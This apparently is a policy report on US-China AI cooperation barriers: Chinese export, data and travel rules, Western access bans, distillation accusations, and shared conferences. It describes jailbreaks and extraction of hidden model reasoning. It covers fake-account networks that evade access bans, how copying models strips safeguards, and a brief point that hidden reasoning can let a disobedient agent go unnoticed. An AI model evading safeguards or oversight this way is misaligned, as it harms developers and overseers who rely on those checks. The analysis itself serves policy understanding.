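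The Data Security Law of 2021 and the rules under it are more precise. A company must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it sends "important data" abroad. Under rules from March 2024, it also needs an assessment to send abroad personal data on a million or more people in a year, or sensitive personal data on 10,000 or more. A company may assume that its data is not "important" unless officials have told it otherwise or published a category that includes it. Companies should therefore usually be able to send test questions and scores abroad freely. A few hundred chat logs from an incident would also fall far below the limits, although privacy law would still apply to them.

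Article 36 of the law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without approval. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese company's systems, the Chinese company would need approval to send its server logs to the FBI, but article 36 would not stop it from sending them to the American company.

In September 2026, China's internet regulator was also investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing users' prompts to Anthropic's Claude, according to a Gizmodo report cited in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026).

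### Undisclosed software flaws

The rules on software flaws affect safety warnings most directly. Regulations that three Chinese agencies issued in 2021 require makers of software or hardware to report a security flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. People who find flaws in other companies' products may not give undisclosed details to any foreign organisation or person except the product's maker.

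A Chinese laboratory may therefore tell OpenAI about a security flaw it finds in OpenAI's app, but it must wait until a flaw in Alibaba's software is public before telling OpenAI about it, even if OpenAI's systems depend on that software.

The two-day rule also affects warnings sent to China. If an American developer privately tells DeepSeek about a security flaw in its app, DeepSeek has to pass the details to the ministry, possibly before it has a fix. The American company's lawyers would therefore have to approve the warning as, in effect, a disclosure to the Chinese government.

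It is unclear whether these rules cover jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests so that a model ignores its safety training. They were written for conventional software, and a jailbreak may involve no faulty code. But CAICT, the ministry's think tank, already runs a database of AI vulnerabilities, so a cautious company might treat a serious jailbreak as reportable.

### The technology export catalogue

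China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The catalogue has included some AI technologies since 2020, among them the kind of recommendation algorithm that TikTok uses. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 more technologies, 23 of them in AI.

The proposed bans cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and agents built for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Another ban would apply to AI that generates and mutates malicious code. The commerce ministry explained in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) that the restricted list would include AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. Models with at least two trillion parameters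 or certain world-leading abilities could also need a licence. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are among the models with more than two trillion parameters, according to Chan's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026).

The exemptions are broad. The controls do not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. They also do not cover foreign use of a Chinese model through an API, website or app, even if the model itself is restricted. The ministry promised automatic licences for several other cases, including new open-source releases, joint research that uses foreign resources and work on international standards. Its spokesperson also told Xinhua that China favoured dialogue with other countries on the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it.

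Under these terms, a Chinese company could share most safety research about as easily as an American one. The exception is research on hacking, which worries both governments. A laboratory testing whether a model can find unknown software flaws may build tools that help the model find them, and those tools could count as restricted technology. The laboratory could probably describe its results in general terms, but it would probably need a licence to send the tools to an American partner.

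The Ministry of Commerce's notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), requires companies to register before they sell a listed technology to a foreign buyer, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. They must name the recipient, the country, the purpose and the expected price. The ministries took comments on the draft catalogue until 15 November, and registration continues until the revised catalogue takes effect.

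The new registration system has not ended open releases. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registration for open releases and overseas licensing within a week, according to a state-media account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the registration rule was in force. Officials had considered a stricter approach. Reuters reported in July that they had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

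### Permission to travel

For private AI companies, the informal limits on travel are newer than most of these rules. In early 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterwards whom they had met. In March 2025, The Information, an American technology news site, reported that the hedge fund behind DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. It is uncertain whether the state had asked the fund to do so. Both reports relied on unnamed sources.

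In 2026, China moved from advising some people at private AI companies on foreign travel to requiring them to get approval for it. It had long restricted travel by university researchers, nuclear scientists and staff of state-owned companies, as 정 (2026) noted in *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*. From early 2026, officials applied similar limits to top AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. By late September they had extended the limits to well-known start-up founders and the heads of strategically important AI companies. The spouses and children of some executives also needed approval, even for short trips. Bloomberg's unnamed sources, who provided these details, expected the limits to cover more people; InternetUA relayed Bloomberg's report.

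A separate, published regulation that took effect on 15 September 2026 lets the authorities bar citizens from leaving China if those citizens break the rules on technology exports or imports in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. Citizens who commit crimes abroad that endanger national security can lose the right to leave for six months to three years after they return, according to AP's *China to enforce exit bans to protect national security* (2026).

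In Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel* (2026), China's immigration agency said that the regulation would not restrict normal activities. But Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that the offences were easy to define vaguely, and that outsiders would learn how China applied the rules only from actual cases.

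The regulation makes the consequences more serious for an AI engineer who misjudges what the export catalogue covers. An American or Chinese engineer who says too much at a workshop may expose the company to a fine or, in a serious case, face prosecution. Under the regulation, a Chinese engineer may also be unable to attend later workshops.

### The Manus case

China's treatment of Manus showed how far the government would go to keep AI technology and talent from moving abroad. Manus is an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In 2025 the company raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff there and moved to Singapore. Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion.

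Chinese officials began investigating almost at once and blocked the deal in April 2026 on national security grounds. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, ordered Meta to undo the purchase, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Meta had said the deal complied fully with the law.

By June, Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order* (Lee, 2026). On 11 August, Manus announced that it would become independent again. It gave affected users until 23 August to back up their work before it deleted data they had created since the sale (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). The founders were back in charge by September, but who would own the company was still undecided. *Manus Resumes Independent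 Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (China Money Network, 2026) mentioned talks that could make Tencent the largest shareholder.

Chinese regulators still had power over Manus after it moved to Singapore. They seem to have cared more about where its technology and developers came from than where it was registered. A Chinese founder can't assume that a foreign office will keep regulators from intervening in contact with American laboratories. But this case concerned a sale that gave Meta control of the whole company, so it is weak evidence of how officials would have reacted if Manus's engineers had merely compared safety tests with Meta's. The case had a broader effect on travel, because the sale made officials more afraid of losing talent, according to Bloomberg.

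### American models in China

MacCarthy (2026) wrote in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that China has not approved any American model for public use. Many Chinese researchers use these models anyway through foreign proxies, and the authorities have tacitly allowed it. The American companies also ban Chinese users.

On 8 July 2026, the industry ministry's National Vulnerability Database warned that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, contained a "security backdoor". It said the software could send users' locations and identifying details to Anthropic without their consent. The week before, Anthropic had confirmed that it had hidden location-tracking code in the product to catch people using it for illicit distillation, and Alibaba had told staff it would ban Claude Code.

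Chow (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks* that the Chinese authorities' warning applied only to versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 of Claude Code, and that users could either uninstall them or upgrade to a version without the alleged backdoor. MacCarthy described the warning more broadly, as telling Chinese users to remove and avoid Anthropic's models. Anthropic replied that people in China had never been authorised to use Claude Code.

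The tracking code existed, so the warning had a factual basis, whatever its political purpose. The lack of lawful access is probably the bigger problem for safety research, because a Chinese laboratory that reports a dangerous weakness in Claude may have to admit that it was using the model against Anthropic's terms.

### Which contacts need approval?

| Contact | What the Chinese side needs | From whom | Evidence |
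|---|---|---|---|
| Discussing a published paper | No export licence | Nobody | Official notice |
| Licensing a listed technology to a foreign company | Registration now, a licence under the draft | Ministry of Commerce | Official notice; final terms may differ |
| Sending important data or large sets of personal data | Security assessment | Cyberspace Administration | Published rules |
| Reporting an undisclosed flaw to its foreign maker | No approval under the 2021 regulations | Nobody | Published rules; unclear for jailbreaks |
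| A foreign trip by a leading AI executive | Approval in advance | No agency publicly identified | Unnamed sources |
| A video call about unpublished safety work | No specific approval in the published rules | Probably the employer | Very little |

The video call would be the easiest contact to arrange, but it has the least guidance. An engineer might reasonably want a government office to approve it first, but it is unclear which one. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* listed eight Chinese government, security and military bodies with a stake in AI, and found that China still had no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. Approval from the industry ministry might not protect the engineer if the Ministry of State Security later disagreed.

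Official events give employees of Chinese AI companies a protected way to meet foreign counterparts. International AI governance is state policy, and the state encourages companies to appear at conferences such as WAIC, where speakers know the contact is welcome because the state backs the event. An engineer who accepts an unplanned call from OpenAI has no such protection, and may lose the right to travel if officials decide that the engineer leaked technology on the call.

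The pressure doesn't stop all contact. Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's written questionnaire in 2026, after the travel limits had begun to apply to private AI companies.

Chinese and American export rules both restrict what a company sends out much more than what it takes in. In an emergency, a Chinese developer could listen to an American warning with little legal risk, but its engineers would need to be more careful if the Americans asked what the company had found on its own servers.

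## Why do Western developers bar Chinese-controlled users?

American developers say they bar Chinese-controlled companies from their closed models mainly because the Chinese state might use the models for military or intelligence work and because Chinese rivals might copy them. Most of the argument is now about copying. In September 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of it, and three US security agencies accused six. The bans have not stopped the copying that the companies describe, but they have left Chinese safety researchers with no lawful way to test most of these models.

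### What the rules say

OpenAI began blocking access to its models from China in mid-2024. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products were unavailable there, though some people reached them through VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

Anthropic already barred users in China. On 4 September 2025, its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations under the control of a barred country "regardless of where they operate". This includes any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in such a country. For example, if a Chinese group owns a holding company in Singapore that owns 60 per cent of a software firm in Berlin, the Berlin firm may not use Claude. A 50-50 joint venture does not exceed the ownership threshold, though Anthropic could still decide that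 the Chinese partner controls it.

OpenAI had limited sales to China a year before Anthropic did, although Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called Anthropic's move the first by a US AI company. Anthropic's ownership test was new.

Other developers' positions varied. Google left mainland China off the list of places where developers could use Gemini. Microsoft kept selling OpenAI's models to business customers in China through its Azure cloud after OpenAI's block took effect. The US security agencies named xAI's Grok among the models that Chinese companies had used in breach of American developers' terms. Meta could hardly enforce a ban on Chinese users of its open Llama models.

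Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or help the intelligence services, even when they operate abroad. It also warned that Chinese companies could use Claude to improve their own models and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies. This second reason is commercial as well as security-related. Still, an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would affect revenue, according to Semafor.

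### How users get round the bans

Anthropic did not explain in its announcement how it would find out who owns a corporate customer. The checks described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) apply to accounts. If an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, the company can ask the user to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail. But proof of identity doesn't show who owns the user's employer, so a company with hidden Chinese owners is probably harder to detect than an individual user in China.

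Many barred users buy access from resellers, which open large numbers of accounts under false identities and send customers' requests through those accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described one network of more than 20,000 accounts, which mixed laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers.

Some resellers also save their customers' conversations and sell them, so an AI lab can collect Claude's answers without opening an account. Anthropic alleged that SenseTime had bought such records for training, and that MiniMax secretly owned a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

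### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer gives many tasks to a strong model (the teacher), saves its answers, and trains a weaker model (the student) to produce similar ones. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

Suppose a laboratory wants its model to write better software. It has 100,000 programming tasks and asks the teacher model for four solutions to each, which takes 400,000 queries. It runs the solutions and keeps the half that work, 200,000 in all, as training examples. At 2,000 tokens each, they total 400 million tokens, or 1/25,000 of the 10 trillion a developer might use to train a large model from scratch. The laboratory must still build the underlying model, but it avoids much of the slow work of teaching that model to solve hard problems. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples when it distilled its R1 model into smaller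 ones in January 2025.

The teacher's reasoning, the working it produces before its final answer, is especially useful for training a student model. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that when OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, those that learned from the full reasoning did better than those that learned from summaries. Developers therefore hide or summarise the reasoning. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra but 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

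O'Shei objected that customers often use the reasoning to notice that an agent has stopped following orders, so hiding it may reduce safety by letting the agent misbehave for longer.

### The accusations

In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. After DeepSeek released R1, the White House AI adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

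The developers made their main public accusations in February 2026. OpenAI accused DeepSeek in a memo to Congress, and Google described a campaign against Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies the same month. In June it accused Alibaba in a letter to lawmakers, according to a summary by Lawfare, a US website on law and national security. On 30 September, OpenAI accused people working for Moonshot, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026).

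| Accuser and date | Accused | Period | Alleged scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2026 | Unnamed companies and researchers | One campaign | Over 100,000 requests |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million exchanges |
| | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million |
| | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million, from over 25,000 accounts |
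| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| | Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | People working for Moonshot, for a "core cluster" | July | 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July |

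Anthropic attributed about 24,000 false accounts to the three companies it named in February. The periods in the table overlap and differ in length, so the totals are a poor way to rank the companies. DeepSeek's daily rate in July was more than three times Moonshot's average from May to July. The figures also include other uses, such as Alibaba's alleged use of Claude to help build its own training systems.

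A single account can look innocent. In the June case, accounts averaged about 26 requests a day, which a busy programmer might also send. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar prompts that all test one skill.

Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek sometimes used Claude to answer their own customers. Over ten days, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 requests to Claude while its customers believed they were using Kimi. The requests included surveillance data from a user whom Anthropic thought was probably linked to the Chinese army. The Chinese internet regulator's reported investigation of both companies suggests that officials in Beijing took the allegation seriously.

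If the allegation is true, anyone who tested Kimi's safety through Moonshot's service during those ten days may have been measuring Claude's refusals without knowing it. Downloading the weights, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, avoids this problem.

### How good is the evidence?

In February Anthropic said it had based its attributions on internet addresses, account data and the timing of product launches, and that other companies had seen some of the same activity. But OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* contains no technical evidence against Moonshot, and OpenAI told CyberScoop that it was withholding details for security reasons.

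On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun of copying American models since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that they presented no direct evidence of state direction. They also called DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost misleading because it left out the value of copied data, but they offered no alternative estimate.

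Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026), and the agencies repeated the claim. But the public could use Fable 5 for only a few days before Anthropic withdrew it on 12 June, and then again from 1 July. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so it could have used Fable's answers late in training, but it is very unlikely to have built most of K3 on them.

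### How the Chinese side answered

The accused companies have mostly been silent. The six companies in the advisory did not immediately respond to reporters, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have 'Systematically' Siphoned AI Models*. Alibaba also did not answer Global Times' questions in June.

The Chinese government has replied instead. Its Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge against Moonshot and argued that distillation was widespread in both China and the United States (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*). After the September advisory, the ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

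Other critics see a commercial motive. Tian Feng, who used to run SenseTime's research institute, said American companies were trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Fortune (2026) mentioned Anthropic's complaint alongside the company's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

The charge of double standards has some merit. The American start-up Thinking Machines Lab trained its Inkling model on data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and critics told Asia Times that this was distillation too. But Thinking Machines disclosed this, and K2.5 was an open-weight model. Anthropic's complaint is about secrecy and fake accounts, so replying that everyone distils doesn't answer it. Not every Chinese company considered the practice acceptable, either. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred his researchers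 from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

### What does a copied model keep?

In distillation, a student model learns what is in the examples it is trained on. Berkeley researchers who trained small models on ChatGPT's answers in 2023 found that the models picked up its style much better than its factual knowledge. Later campaigns collected reasoning and working code, which should teach a student more. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, said in Just Security that distillation was "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress. Kratsios doubted that the gains would last as American companies got better at blocking the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

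Anthropic wrote in February that copied models were unlikely to keep its safeguards. By September it said without qualification that the safeguards do not transfer. This is clearly true of account bans and the separate programs that screen requests, because they are not part of Claude's answers. A copied model could still learn to refuse if its training examples included refusals, but a laboratory collecting solutions to programming tasks would probably throw them out as failures.

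The student model's behaviour then depends heavily on the safety training its own developer adds. GLM-5.2 did not refuse browser attacks in CAISI's tests, which is consistent with safeguards being lost in copying, but a model that Z.ai had trained without any American data could have behaved the same way.

In Anthropic's research, a model trained on another model's answers could help with dangerous biological or hacking work even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject. If this holds more generally, blocking questions about pathogens would not be enough to stop a rival from gaining those skills.

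Anthropic's account of Z.ai suggests that safeguards can at least make copying harder. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai allegedly tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because Fable's protections spoiled the results. It then allegedly turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because its employees thought those models had weaker safeguards. GLM-5.3 became the best open-weight model at hacking in Barry's comparison. American developers therefore depend on each other's safeguards, since a careful company gains little if a rival's model of similar ability is easier to copy.

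### How American companies share warnings

Anthropic passes technical signs of these campaigns to other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. OpenAI shared its findings on the July campaign with groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of mostly American developers, because other companies' models had the same weakness. American and Chinese developers can't easily exchange similar warnings.

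The security agencies want such sharing to extend across developers, cloud companies and resellers. SecureWorld pointed out that the agencies didn't say who should organise it or how the law would protect companies that took part.

OpenAI sent its memo on distillation to the House committee on China, and Mahmood cited it in testimony there in April. But the main US measures by September came from the executive branch. They included a White House memo in April, which Lawfare reported, and a State Department cable asking diplomats to raise the issue with foreign governments, according to TechRadar. The administration also threatened sanctions. US policy on distillation appears to rest on a White House memo rather than a statute.

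### What the bans do to safety work

The ownership rule is a reasonable way to keep Claude out of a Chinese company's ordinary products, because a company that buys openly has to say who it is. It works much less well against copying, because it cuts off only the Chinese laboratories that obey it. A laboratory willing to use false accounts can ignore the rule and may collect millions of answers.

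The restrictions also hurt safety researchers. Anthropic's announcement includes no exception for safety work, so a Chinese researcher can't lawfully do even a short test of Claude. An American can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it for as long as they like.

A researcher who buys access from a reseller may not get reliable results either. Safety tests often look like distillation, with thousands of similar prompts and questions about the model's reasoning. The agencies advised developers to give suspected copiers worse answers without telling them. They also said safety researchers should know about such changes, but a Chinese tester on a reseller's account can't identify themselves without losing the account. The tester could then mistake the degraded answers for Claude's normal ones and publish a misleading finding about its weaknesses.

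Developers could allow some testing by giving a few named Chinese researchers supervised accounts with usage limits. A test with 10,000 questions is far smaller than the 400,000 queries in the example above. But even a small set of good answers has some training value, so a developer would have to choose the researchers and tests carefully. It would also have to consider the risk of another government order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026.

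The harder problem is a lack of trust. Anthropic gives each laboratory it accuses a threat-group number, in a report that also covers Russian spies and a network of fake dating apps. Z.ai, which signed the Seoul Commitments alongside Anthropic, is GTG-16006. China's vulnerability database has also carried a warning about Anthropic's software. An engineer at Anthropic or Z.ai who wanted to compare safety tests with the other company would now have to persuade their security department first.

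The accusations also concern individuals. Anthropic traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It didn't publish their names, so a Chinese researcher who meets Anthropic staff at a conference may not know whether the company has linked any of the accounts to them.

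## Where do researchers from both sides meet?

Researchers from Western and Chinese AI companies meet mostly at the large machine learning conferences, where people working in China are now the largest group of authors. Conferences in China devote more time to safety, but the prominent Westerners who speak there tend to be professors and former executives. Meeting became harder in March 2026, when NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, announced that it would reject papers from institutions under US sanctions. It withdrew the rule within days, but China's main scientific association kept up its boycott.

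### Western speakers at Chinese conferences

The best-known early case is Sam Altman's June 2023 talk, given by video link, to the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed research institute. He asked Chinese researchers to help make AI safe. OpenAI has since blocked users in China, and the academy is now on the US Entity List, so an American company would probably consult its lawyers before accepting a similar invitation.

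WAIC, the July conference in Shanghai, is larger and more political. China's premier opened it in 2024 and 2025, and Xi Jinping gave the keynote in 2026. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that 1,568 experts attended that year, including 432 foreign guest speakers. The city did not say how many of the 432 worked for AI companies.

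In its account of the three main sessions in 2025, Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) named five speakers from Western universities: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, David Patterson and Gillian Hadfield. It also named three former executives of American companies: Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Harry Shum and Craig Mundie, who had held senior research posts at Microsoft. It identified none of the speakers as a current employee of a Western frontier developer, though it described Mundie as a senior adviser to Microsoft.

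The safety forum that Concordia AI runs at WAIC has a similar mix. In 2024, it hosted Bengio, a former president of Baidu and several Chinese institute directors. Concordia AI listed five headliners for 2026: Bengio, the American sociologist Alondra Nelson, the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Of the five, only Zhou runs an organisation that trains frontier models.

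Western companies have good reasons not to speak at WAIC. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, called WAIC 2026 a crucial venue for Beijing to promote its own model of global AI development. An American executive who spoke there could expect questions from Congress. Professors have less to lose and can speak more freely about risk, but they can't say what OpenAI would do if a Chinese company reported a dangerous flaw.

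In the days before WAIC 2025, Chinese and Western scientists met in Shanghai for the fourth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They issued the "Shanghai Consensus", which asks frontier developers for assurances that their models are safe, and calls for verifiable limits on AI behaviour and more research on systems that are safe by design. A few of the signers had company ties, including Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun. Their signatures don't bind either company.

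### What people said and agreed in Shanghai

At WAIC 2025, CnAISDA organised the conference's first main session devoted to safety and presented its revised safety pledge there. CAICT president Yu Xiaohui warned that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The warning is somewhat notable because most of the test results CAICT had published until then concerned much milder problems.

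The conference also issued an action plan on global AI governance with 13 proposals. Two would matter to the companies. One calls for shared safety-testing platforms whose results different countries would accept, and the other for a worldwide framework for exchanging information about threats. But the plan came out in the conference's name, without direct backing from the central government, and Concordia AI could not find a body responsible for carrying it out.

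The meeting most relevant to companies was a private workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI, held by Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and institutes at Oxford and Tsinghua. People from industry, academia and international organisations attended. The Chatham House Rule applied, so it isn't public which companies sent someone or whether any exchanged contact details.

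In 2026 safety came up in Xi's speech and at many smaller events. Brian Tse, who founded Concordia AI, told Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, that he was hearing more discussion of cybersecurity in China. Concordia AI's forum covered open weights and AI systems that improve themselves. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) describes another forum, with more than 300 representatives of governments, UN agencies, universities, industry and civil society. The week's main agreement, though, was between governments. Twenty-nine countries, none of them a major Western democracy, founded a World AI Cooperation Organization.

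In their report from WAIC 2026, Graylin and colleagues describe different impressions of how seriously China takes catastrophic risk. Paul Triolo saw a major change since 2025 and quoted a leading safety researcher who joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Alvin Graylin's contacts told him that loss of control was largely absent from Chinese laboratories' priorities and that the laboratories paid fairly little attention to weapons misuse.

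Both may be right, because Triolo was mainly describing research institutes and Graylin was describing the companies. A Western developer that wanted to discuss an AI system escaping human control would probably get further with the Shanghai AI Laboratory than with a commercial start-up. Graylin thought it would be easier to start with shared work against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI.

He also found unprompted support for an international standard for safety tests, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. The people he spoke to were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep to an agreement.

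### The machine learning conferences

Machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. Those whose papers are accepted usually stand beside a poster of their work for an hour or two and answer questions from anyone interested. The main general conferences are NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI.

At NeurIPS in 2025, 41 per cent of authors worked in China and 34 per cent in the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* In 2022, 27 per cent worked in China and 46 per cent in the United States. The estimate is based on a sample of more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors, so sampling error can't explain a change this large. Peking University replaced Google as the institution with the most authors.

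Researchers on the two sides have more personal ties than their places of work suggest. Carnegie also found that 57 per cent of the 2025 authors had taken their first degree in China, and that such graduates made up a larger share of researchers working in the United States than in 2022. Some of the engineers now at competing laboratories in California and Beijing must have studied together.

According to PulseAugur's *China leads AI conference paper submissions amid US tensions*, an automated summary of a press report, over half of the papers accepted to ICLR 2026 came from mainland China and Hong Kong.

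Chinese companies send many of their own staff to international machine-learning conferences. The sponsors of ICML in Seoul in July 2026 included Alibaba, ByteDance, Xiaomi, Tencent, Huawei and Baidu, according to *ICML 2026现场直击* (2026) by the technology site Leiphone (雷峰网). Alibaba had more than 170 papers at the conference and Tencent more than 50. On the evening of 8 July, Alibaba, ByteDance and Xiaomi each hosted a dinner where guests could meet technical leaders and paper authors. Ant Group took over a nearby café so that people could talk to its team heads, including the head of security, without an agenda.

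The companies were there to hire. A safety researcher from Anthropic could presumably have walked into the café, but the hosts would have wondered why. Still, the events brought the right people together, and nobody needed a government's help to arrange them.

Two ICML sponsors, Huawei and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, are on the Entity List. American engineers could still visit their stands, but would have to be careful about discussing their own unpublished work.

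Some contact lasts much longer than a conference week. NeurIPS (2026) lists people from Ant Group, Cohere and Google DeepMind among the chairs of its 2026 track on evaluations and datasets, which covers ways of testing models. Ant Group signed the AIIA Commitments and Cohere signed the Seoul ones. The chairs spend months deciding together which tests are sound, though they do this as academics and not on behalf of their employers.

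### The dispute over sanctioned institutions

On 23 March 2026, NeurIPS published a handbook for its December conference with a new rule against reviewing or publishing papers from institutions under US sanctions. The handbook linked to a broad government database of these institutions. The database covered dozens of Chinese organisations, including large telecoms companies and the image-recognition firms Megvii and CloudWalk, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

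The foundation that runs NeurIPS is based in San Diego, so it has to follow American law wherever the conference takes place. The law didn't require a rule this broad, though. It can bar the foundation from dealing with institutions on the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, but the Entity List doesn't stop a conference from reviewing and publishing papers from the institutions on it.

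Readers had trouble telling the lists apart. A summary attached to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) placed Huawei on the Treasury list, apparently by mistake.

Chinese researchers reacted within days. By 26 March, several senior researchers had resigned from roles at NeurIPS, Caixin Global reported. The China Computer Federation and the Chinese Association of Automation urged members not to submit papers to the conference or do academic work for it. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's main umbrella body for scientists, accused the organisers of "injecting political hegemony into academic exchange", The Star reported in *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026).

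NeurIPS backed down and apologised on 27 March, four days after the handbook appeared (The Transmitter, *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*, 2026). The organisers said they had linked to a government tool that went well beyond their legal duties, and blamed a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers. They said they had never meant to exclude anyone they didn't have to. NeurIPS has since cut the handbook's section on institutional eligibility to a single line that refers authors to US State Department guidelines (NeurIPS, 2026).

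On the same day, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) stopped taking applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026, according to its *Statement* (2026). It redirected the money to Chinese conferences and to foreign ones that respect Chinese scholars' rights. CAST also said that papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 would no longer count as representative achievements in applications for its own projects. However, Chinese scientific societies could still recognise a paper's influence after assessing it themselves.

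The apology did not change CAST's position. In April one Chinese scientist, a former area chair at NeurIPS, told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. CAST and other national bodies had meanwhile asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make their events more competitive. If those events do become more competitive, Western researchers may have to travel to China to meet people they used to meet at NeurIPS.

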